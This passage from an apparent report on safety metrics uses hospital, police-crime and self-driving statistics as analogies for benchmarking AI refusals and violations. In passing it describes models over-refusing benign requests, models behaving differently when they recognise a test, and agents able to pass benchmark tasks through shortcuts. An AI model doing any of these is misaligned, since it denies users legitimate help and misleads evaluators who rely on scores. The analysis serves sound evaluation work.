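### Staff reports of mistakes

Hospitals also count the mistakes that their own staff report. England's National Reporting and Learning System, which began in 2003, collects reports of events that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.9 million of these reports in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* The reports came from 148 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals. Staff filed about 67,000 reports from 2003 to 2005 and 1.09 million in 2013. Hospitals can't have become that much more dangerous in a decade, so nearly all of the rise must come from staff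 using the system more.

An earlier study, which Howell and colleagues cite, compared the reports with patients' case notes and found that the reporting system had picked up only 5% of the errors that caused harm. When so few errors are reported, a small change in reporting can hide a large change in safety. If a hospital's staff began to report 10% of harmful errors instead of 5%, its recorded rate would stay the same even if the hospital had halved the number of those errors.

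The national regulator was nevertheless using reporting rates to assess hospitals. In the 2011 data, those rates had almost no correlation with a standard measure of mortality (−0.01) or with patients' ratings of their care (0.09). They correlated slightly more strongly with how staff said management responded to incidents. Trusts tended to have higher rates where staff said management encouraged reporting (0.26) and lower rates where staff said it punished the people involved (−0.18).

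All of these correlations are weak. With about 150 trusts, the data rule out a strong link between reporting and mortality but not a slight one. Mortality is also a disputed measure of hospital quality. Still, a regulator that treats many reports as a sign of danger would probably give lower ratings to some of the hospitals that report more openly.

Howell and colleagues recommend against using reporting rates to assess safety. They suggest that hospitals report a short list of precisely defined incidents, and that analysts read the written accounts to learn why things go wrong. A red-teamer's findings serve the same purpose.

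### Recorded crime and the survey of victims

Police statistics can go wrong at two points, because a victim has to report the crime and the police then have to record it. Leaving aside offences that the police record by mistake,

recorded offences = crimes × share reported to the police × share of reports recorded

Victims in England and Wales reported about 42% of the crimes for which a comparison is possible, according to the Office for National Statistics' quality guide, *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026). The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, audits the last term in the formula by checking whether the police recorded the reported crimes they should have. The first three columns of this table come from its *How effectively do the police record crime?* (2025), and the last column is the ratio of the two percentages.

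| | Reports recorded, 2014 | Reports recorded, 2023–25 | Rise in recorded crime if nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 80.5% | 94.8% | 18% |
| Violent crime | 66.9% | 93.6% | 40% |
| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 95.9% | 29% |

If the number of violent crimes and the share that victims report had stayed the same, better recording would have raised the official count of violence by 40%. The police would have looked worse because they were recording crimes more accurately. The 2014 estimate for all crime has a margin of error of 2 points either way, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), which is small compared with the change.

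LBC reports that the police recorded 4.2 million crimes in 2014/15 and 6.6 million in the year to June 2025, a 57% increase. The ONS says improvements in recording standards largely explain the increase. By the inspectors' figures, fuller recording of what victims reported would account for a rise of about 18%, less than a third of the increase. This comparison is rough because the inspectors' figures exclude fraud. New offences, rule changes, greater willingness to report or a rise in crime itself could explain much of the rest.

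The Crime Survey for England and Wales avoids both steps in the formula. Interviewers visit about 31,000 people at home and ask about crimes against them in the past 12 months, including unreported ones. In 2012 the ONS took over the survey from the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, which made the survey look more independent. The survey's main methods have stayed comparable since 1981.

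The two sources show very different trends in violence. In October 2026, ONS estimated from the survey that violent incidents had fallen from 4.5 million in 1995 to 939,000 in the year to June 2026, and by 36% over the last decade. Police-recorded violence rose sharply after 2015, which ONS attributes mainly to better recording. For example, Ashmore reported in *Police recorded crime rises 13%* that recorded violence rose by 19% in the year to June 2017, while the survey suggested that crime as a whole was falling.

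A change of rules can have a similar effect. In April 2025 the Home Office made clear that the police should record a robbery when a shoplifter uses or threatens violence. In the year to June 2026, recorded robberies of businesses rose by 67% to 31,089, while robberies of individuals fell by 7%. Total robberies rose by 10%, but would have fallen by about 5% if business robberies had stayed level. A developer would create a similar problem by changing the instructions of the model that judges violations partway through a comparison.

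The survey has problems of its own. It leaves out homicide, crimes against businesses, and people living in places such as care homes and prisons. So few respondents report being robbed that the robbery estimate varies a lot from year to year, so ONS prefers police data for robbery, as it does for homicide and weapon offences. Only 48% of the people selected took part in the year to March 2026, down from 70% in 2018/19, although ONS found that this has had little effect on the reliability of the estimates.

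Even an independent measure can change when someone alters the instrument. The survey's estimate of the share of people who suffered domestic abuse in the past year rose from 7.8% in the year to March 2025 to 9.6% in the year to March 2026. ONS thinks changes to the questionnaire affected the size of the increase, but that some of it was real.

Other records can sometimes provide a check where the survey can't. Police-recorded knife offences fell 6% in the year to June 2026, and hospital admissions for assaults with sharp objects fell 8%. Doctors admit patients without consulting police files, so the agreement is decent evidence of a real fall.

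The inspectors' audits estimate how many reported crimes the police fail to record, which allows a correction like the one for a judge's errors. HMICFRS calculates that the police failed to record about 285,000 crimes in the year to March 2025, and that about 2.3% of the crimes they did record shouldn't have been recorded. A national correction doesn't work for individual forces, because they recorded anywhere from 86.4% to 98.1% of reported crimes. A force that moved from the bottom of that range to the top would record 14% more crime even if the number of reported crimes stayed the same. An audit of police files also can't find crimes that victims never reported.

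### Disengagements on California's roads

Until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how many miles the cars had driven in autonomous mode and how often that mode had disengaged. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement happened when the car detected a failure in its own technology, or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. In a car with no driver, it happened when safety required someone to switch the technology off.

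A company's disengagements per mile depend on where its cars drive, so ranking companies by this rate can be misleading. In a made-up example, a new car needs half as many disengagements per mile as an old one on each type of road.

| | Old car | New car |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| City miles | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Disengagements per 100,000 highway miles | 5 | 2.5 |
| Disengagements per 100,000 city miles | 50 | 25 |
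| Disengagements per 100,000 miles, all roads | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| The same, on the old car's mix of roads | 9.5 | 4.75 |

The company sends the new car into the city because it has improved, and the car's overall rate more than doubles. Standardising on the old mix of roads recovers the true improvement, but that requires separate figures for each type of road. City streets also vary, so even those figures might not be enough.

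The definition also relies on the judgment of the test driver, who has a second or two to decide whether safety requires taking over. Suppose a cautious driver takes over ten times, and the car would have driven safely without help eight of those times. A bolder driver who waited would record only two disengagements in the same car, but with a greater risk of a crash. A company could therefore lower its rate by telling its drivers to wait, so the measure can encourage riskier testing.

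The best cars could also drop out of the count, because once a company had a permit for commercial service, it no longer had to report disengagements for the cars operating under it. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California. A count that excludes such trips covers only the cars still in testing, which may well be less finished.

On April 28, 2026, California ended disengagement reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new reports on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. Under a December 2025 draft, companies testing driverless cars would report failures monthly and commercial operators would report quarterly, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

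The new measures depend less on a test driver's nerves, but the operator can still affect each of them.

A takeover counts as a system failure when the test driver steps in because a malfunction prevents the car from driving reliably. Takeovers by a driver who only felt uneasy should therefore not count. Someone at the company still has to decide whether there was a malfunction, and the rule may miss cases in which the software works as designed but misjudges a gap in traffic.

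Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Instruments can measure all of this without human judgement. But a car that fails to see a child in the road doesn't brake for the child, so it adds nothing to the count. Fixing that blind spot makes the car safer but raises its hard-braking rate, so on its own the measure fails the right-direction condition.

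Companies must also report what kind of object the car perceived before it braked, which could help separate good stops from needless ones. But that information comes from the car's own perception system, which may be wrong about what was there. Because of the 35 mph limit, a company that tests mainly on slow city streets will have few reportable events, so a fair rate would divide them by miles on faster roads, not by all miles. Companies have to report hard braking only for cars in testing, so the count again leaves out cars in commercial service.

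An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. If a remote assistant only gives advice and the car then drives on by itself, the stop doesn't appear to count. An operator could therefore reduce its immobilisations by hiring more assistants, without improving the software. Other road users would benefit because the lane would clear sooner, but the lower count would mislead anyone using it to judge how well the car drives.

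The definition may also leave out many long stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, but according to the California State Assembly they eventually completed their trips. The state has so far learned of such incidents only from news reports and social media, and most have happened late at night with few witnesses. The first official figures will probably look like a sharp increase, partly because of surveillance bias in reverse, since nobody counted the incidents properly before.

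Miles travelled are the hardest of the new figures to dispute, and every rate needs them. But a total doesn't show which kinds of road the cars drove on, so the problem in the worked example remains unless companies also break the miles down by road type. The rules are too recent for a full year of data, and nobody can yet say whether the new figures predict crashes better than disengagements did. Crash reports now cover cars in commercial service as well as test cars. They depend much less on a company's judgement, but crashes are so rare that a small fleet may take a long time to show a difference.

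### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Of these repairs, the victim survey has worked best, because it counts crimes independently of the police. The new clot measure uses better data, but the data still come from the hospitals that decide whom to scan, so the original problem remains. California has removed only some of the operator's influence.

A survey of chatbot users would work less well than a survey of crime victims, because people know when their car has been stolen but may never find out that a chatbot gave them a false answer. If a criminal uses a model to write a fraudulent email, the victim cannot tell that a model was involved. Users could report needless refusals much more reliably, since they see those happen.

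Researchers could also detect surveillance bias in hospitals because thousands of hospitals treat similar patients and scan them at different rates. Only a handful of companies develop leading models, and they have different users, rules and monitors. Comparing how hard each company looks for violations with how many it records would involve too few companies to support a conclusion.

AI developers have an advantage over hospitals because they can run a new monitor on old logs, while hospitals can't go back and scan last year's patients. Developers can also give an old model and a new one exactly the same task. Police forces can't make that kind of comparison between two years, because the crimes themselves are different.

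Searching for violations can distort the results more when the subject is a model. Looking for a blood clot doesn't change its size, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently, so closer scrutiny can change the number of violations as well as the share that testers find. Police officers also change their behaviour under scrutiny, and the inspections began because of worries that performance targets were affecting how crimes were recorded. But the inspectors could check officers' decisions against the original calls from the public, which the officers hadn't written.

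## Testing and redesigning a metric

Hospitals and police forces learned about most of these faults after years of publishing the figures. AI developers can find many of them before comparing any models, because they can run a test on any system they like, including ones nobody would want to use.

### Scoring useless systems

A good way to start testing a metric is to score three short scripts on it: one that refuses every request, one that does nothing and one that imitates a system that complies with everything. If any of them scores better than a working model, the metric can't support a comparison on its own.

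The table scores two of them on the test from the first worked case, which had 10 harmful requests and 90 benign ones. (When each case is a single reply, doing nothing amounts to refusing.)

| Metric | Refuses everything | Answers everything | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests refused | 100% | 0% | 30% | 12% |
| Harmful requests refused | 100% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Requests handled correctly | 10% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
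| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Both refusal rates reward a system that refuses everything. On the share of requests handled correctly, a system that answers everything scores 90%, because nine requests in ten are benign, while the old model scores 78%. Only Youden's J ranks both the always-refusing and the always-answering system below both models.

Checking how a system that does nothing would score matters more in tests of agents. τ-bench tests agents that handle customer service for an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes if it leaves the records unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o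 passed 35%. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would have exposed the flaw, because the empty agent would have scored about 0% on the possible tasks and 100% on the impossible ones.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar problem with R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell unsafe records of agents' actions from safe ones. Its main score is F1. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a system that always answers "unsafe" gets

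F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe (π = 0.527), so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Llama 3.1 8B labelled nearly every record unsafe and got only 4% of the safe ones right. Its published error rates imply an F1 of about 0.70, the same as for o3-mini, which got 97% of the safe records right but missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records labelled correctly, is 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.5 for any constant answer.

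Benchmarks for judges also need to be checked. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of theirs partly because the correct option came first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" got a perfect score. They now publish the scores of simple rules, such as picking the longer option, and a threshold that the best judge must clear before they treat a task as informative.

Evaluators should also run a perfect system, such as a script containing all the right responses. If it doesn't get full marks, either some of the labels are wrong or the judge is scoring incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver to show that each task can be done.

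Real models can partly adopt a useless strategy, such as refusing every prompt. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models with higher safety scores tended to over-refuse more (rank correlation 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the benign borderline prompts, so part of their safety scores may come from general caution.

### Making known changes

A metric that ranks the useless systems last may still misrank good ones, so the next test uses a real system. The evaluator makes a change whose effect is known in advance, then checks that the score moves in the right direction, or stays the same if nothing relevant changed.

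| What the system might affect | Change to make | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases count | Decline the hardest legitimate tasks | Get no better |
| How long a run lasts | Work for longer, with the same care at each step | Stay the same, if it is meant to measure care |
| The judge's errors | Reword the responses without changing their content | Stay the same |
| General caution | Refuse a random fifth of the benign requests | Get worse |
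| Which prompts it faces | Use prompts that a different model failed | Keep the models in the same order |
| Whether it recognises a test | Remove signs of a test | Stay about the same |

The easiest way to test a metric is to edit recorded responses. An evaluator can replace 20 needless refusals with good answers, rerun the judge and recalculate the score in an afternoon. These edits can't show how the system affects the prompts it receives or whether it recognises a test, because both require running the system.

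Open models whose developers publish each stage of training provide larger changes on which to test a metric. The developers of Tülu 3 added training data meant to reduce over-refusal, and it worked on ordinary text, where Zhang and colleagues found that refusals of benign requests fell from 45% to 16% over the three stages, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 100% to 96%. A sound metric should show a large improvement. With two further kinds of disguised text, refusals of harmful requests fell by 21 and 17 points, while J rose by 0.30 and 0.36. A test containing only harmful requests would have shown a serious loss of safety. Zhang and colleagues trust those two results less than their others, because the models often just repeated the disguised text and the judge counted that as refusing.

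The researchers also tested their attack judge on easy cases with known answers. They sent the four models plain benign requests, so any "successful attack" had to be a mistake by the judge. The judge flagged 61% to 70% of the responses, so the researchers reported no attack success rates.

A change in a live system has to affect enough cases to stand out from chance. If five cases change, all in the same direction, the usual two-sided test gives p = 0.06, and if six do, it gives p = 0.03. If two versions differ on only a handful of test cases, the test can't confirm that a metric works.

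Comparing a new metric with an established one across several models is a weaker check, especially when there are few models. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues at first found that those that did better on one safety test tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

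### Counting every case

If a metric fails these tests, the most useful repair is usually to choose the full list of cases before running any system, and then to assign every case an outcome. Four outcomes cover most tests: useful and safe, safe but unhelpful, declined, and violation. Cases that end in a technical failure need a separate row, with worst-case bounds if there are many.

In this made-up example, an old and a new model face the same harmful and benign requests.

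| Outcome | Harmful, old | Harmful, new | Benign, old | Benign, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and safe | 3% | 18% | 66% | 91% |
| Safe but unhelpful | 5% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Declined | 86% | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Violation | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

A response to a harmful request can be useful and safe, for example if it leaves out the dangerous part and helps with a legitimate need behind the request. The new model's refusal rate on harmful requests is 21 points lower than the old model's, but its violation rate is only 2 points higher.

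A refusal metric needs a way to separate justified refusals from needless ones. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, labels unsafe actions, needless refusals and justified refusals separately. Fixed checks of the agent's permissions settle the clear cases, and a language model judges the rest. By contrast, *MemRiskBench* (2026) counts every refusal as a failure in its standard scoring, even in two categories of task where refusing is the safe response. It also reports a second set of scores that gives credit for those refusals.

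Technical failures can be too common to ignore. On InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow instructions planted in their data, Wang and colleagues got valid outputs in 38.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For the model with the fewest valid outputs, the worst-case bounds, which count all invalid outputs as safe or all as unsafe, are 61 points apart. Its score on valid outputs is therefore weak evidence of its overall safety.

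A full table is still unusual. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 report only safety, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them, and one measures over-refusal. Only two weight violations by severity, so most would count an unnecessary notification the same as a large payment to the wrong account.

### Revising a test

A fixed list of test cases goes out of date when models pass nearly all of them or the outside world changes. OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, relied on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section, which lowered a leading open agent's score on that section by 28 points even though the agent had not changed.

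The best way to preserve the trend is to rerun the old model on the revised test. If the old model is no longer available, evaluators can link the two versions of the test through the cases that appear in both. For example, if the revised test has 200 cases from the first version and 500 new ones, evaluators can compare the old model's earlier results on the 200 shared cases with the new model's results on the same cases.

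| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on the common cases | 10% | 6% |
| Violations on the new cases | 30% (estimated) | 20% |
| Violations on the whole revised test | 25% (estimated) | 16% |

If the old model also had a 10% violation rate on the whole first version, the published rate rises from 10% to 16%, and the new model looks worse. To fill in the missing figures, the evaluator assumes that the new cases are harder than the common ones by the same factor for both models, measured in odds:

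old model's odds on new cases = its odds on common cases × (new model's odds on new cases ÷ its odds on common cases)

This gives odds of (10/90) × (20/80) ÷ (6/94) = 0.435, which is a violation rate of 30%. The new model is probably the safer one. The assumption fails if the evaluator chose the new cases because one of the models performed poorly on them.

Two hundred common cases are too few here. The old model commits only 20 violations on them and the new one 12, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 30% runs from about 17% to 48%. With 2,000 common cases and the same violation rates, the interval would run from about 26% to 36%. Common cases also have to stay secret.

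Statistical models that estimate each case's difficulty can use all the results at once. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe such a method in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST illustrates it with 22 AI models on three ability benchmarks. The same estimates could link two versions of a safety test if the versions have enough cases in common or were run on enough of the same AI models.

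Each revision of a metric needs new checks, because repairs can introduce new flaws. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends a fresh audit whenever the tasks, the checking program, the agent's harness or the scoring rule changes. When Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark, they balanced the lengths of the options so that a judge couldn't succeed by picking the longer one, but this made some items systematically harder than others.

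### What the guidance requires

Guidance on designing and reporting benchmarks has multiplied since 2025, but most of it concerns ability. Zhu and colleagues published a checklist that covers whether a task requires the ability being tested, whether a passing score means success, and how to report the results. It calls for comparisons with suitable baselines, measures of statistical significance and evidence of the judge's accuracy. Of ten well-known agent benchmarks, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven in their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Using the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, removed an overestimate of 33 points.

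*Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, measure its components separately, number each version of a test and keep full logs. They should also check automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample, report uncertainty, and record whether the model's safeguards were on. If a model's output mentions being tested, they should report that alongside the results. The document excludes tests of refusals, tests of how models tend to behave, and most of the problems specific to agents, which are the areas where system-dependent metrics do the most harm.

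Its advice to use the same graders for every model also needs a qualification. Shared graders are meant to ensure that differences in scores reflect the outputs and not the grading, but a single judge can still make more mistakes with one model than with another, as the worked example with two systems showed. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. Their other recommendations follow from their two requirements for comparing rates, which are comparable estimands and valid measurements.

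NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

Li and colleagues go furthest on safety. They propose that every new agent safety benchmark report at least eight things:

- the threat it models and the powers the agent has;
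- how realistic the environment is;
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness;
- the over-refusal rate on benign tasks;
- harm weighted by severity;
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals;
- how the researchers checked any model used as a judge;
- the correlation with tests of general ability.

They also want researchers to compare agents' safety at equal usefulness and to track progress on a shared set of eight to ten benchmarks. No benchmark has to follow these researchers' proposals. Neither their list nor the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues includes a known-change test, although it would take little work compared with the other recommendations.

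### Choosing between the two models

In the outcome table, the old model complies with 6% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of benign ones, while the new model complies with 8% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of benign ones. The right-direction condition can't settle the choice between them, so someone has to weigh the two kinds of mistake.

Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, and let one harmful answer cost as much as *c* needless refusals. The average cost per request is

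cost = *h* × *c* × (share of harmful requests complied with) + (1 − *h*) × (share of benign requests refused)

The old model costs 0.06*hc* + 0.30(1 − *h*) and the new one 0.08*hc* + 0.05(1 − *h*). The new model is therefore better when 0.02*hc* is less than 0.25(1 − *h*), or

*c* < 12.5(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*

| Harmful share of requests | The new model is better if *c* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 12,500 |
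| 1% | about 1,240 |
| 10% | about 112 |
| 50% | 12.5 |

If 1% of requests are harmful, the new model would give 200 more harmful answers and 247,500 fewer needless refusals per million requests. The developer should estimate the harmful share from expected use. Many tests contain equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and a developer who used that mix would set the threshold about a hundred times too low for a product where 1% of requests are harmful. The developer should also correct both models' rates for the judge's errors before using them.

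If each violation rate comes from 500 harmful prompts, sampling error gives the 2-point difference a 95% interval of about −1 to 5 points. Even if the true difference were 5 points, at a harmful share of 1% the new model would be better for any *c* below about 480.

The useless systems are worth another look at this stage. Refusing everything costs 1 − *h* per request, which at a harmful share of 1% beats the new model once *c* exceeds about 1,180. The old model beats the new one only above 1,240. So if harmful answers are bad enough to justify going back to the old model, refusing everything is better still, and the old model is never the best of the three. Its extra caution is no more discerning than chance. A developer could take the new model, make it refuse a random 26% of requests, and get a system that refuses 30% of benign requests and complies with 5.9% of harmful ones. (The margin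 over the old model's 6% is tiny, and slightly different true rates could reverse it.)

A single value of *c* also hides differences in severity. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and 99 of every 100 harmful requests are fairly mild, with a *c* of 100, while the other could contribute to a catastrophe, with a *c* of 1,000,000. The average *c* is about 10,100, which favours refusing everything. No developer of a general chatbot would accept that, but a separate filter can block the dangerous subject instead. If 0.5% of benign requests concern that subject and the filter blocks all requests about it, the loss per request is 0.13 with the new model and 0.36 with the old one. If the filter misses 1% of the dangerous requests, the losses are 0.21 and 0.42. On these assumptions, the developer should release the new model with the filter.

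### Objections to the redesign

Choosing *c* is a moral judgment, and a company with a product to sell may choose a convenient value. But simpler metrics also imply a value of *c*. A test with only harmful requests gives needless refusals no weight. Scoring a model by the share of requests it handles correctly is equivalent to setting *c* at 1. Using Youden's J is equivalent to setting it at (1 − *h*) ÷ *h*, which is 99 when 1% of requests are harmful. If the developer publishes both error rates, readers can calculate the threshold, and they often won't need to agree on *c*. For example, at a harmful share of 1%, a reader who sets *c* at 50 and one who sets it at 500 would both choose the new model.

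Some people would reject any trade-off between needless refusals and help with a weapon of mass destruction. For harms like that, it makes more sense for the developer to rule out every model whose violation rate is above a fixed ceiling, then pick the most useful of the rest. The International Network's guidance similarly suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But a low ceiling requires a lot of testing. If a model commits no violations in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a violation. A ceiling on the rate also allows more harm as use grows. And a model that refuses everything will always pass, so developers still have to report over-refusal.

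Regulators and customers have good reason to want one number, because it is hard to write a rule or a contract around a table. A regulator could fix *h* and *c* in advance and use the resulting cost as the official score, with the table published underneath. That would work for one kind of product and one set of harms. It wouldn't justify a general safety score, because three agent safety tests ranked the same 18 models very differently in the study by Wang and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest model on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it was the worst at recognising safe records as safe. The harmful-task test gives credit for any step the agent fails to complete, whatever the reason, so the model may have ranked first partly because it was unable to complete the tasks.

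Developers will train towards a redesigned metric just as they did towards the old one. The redesign at least removes the easiest way to raise the score, because refusing more benign requests now lowers it. A developer could still train on the published benign prompts, so some test cases should stay secret. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, but it will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

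Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the test itself has a shortcut. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* examined a set of tasks called AutoLab and found 24 that an agent could pass without doing the intended work. In 19 of them, the shortcut came from hidden data that the agent could reach or from the way the test ran and scored the agent's work. Several agents did the intended work anyway, but the next model might not, so the paper recommends closing the shortcuts.
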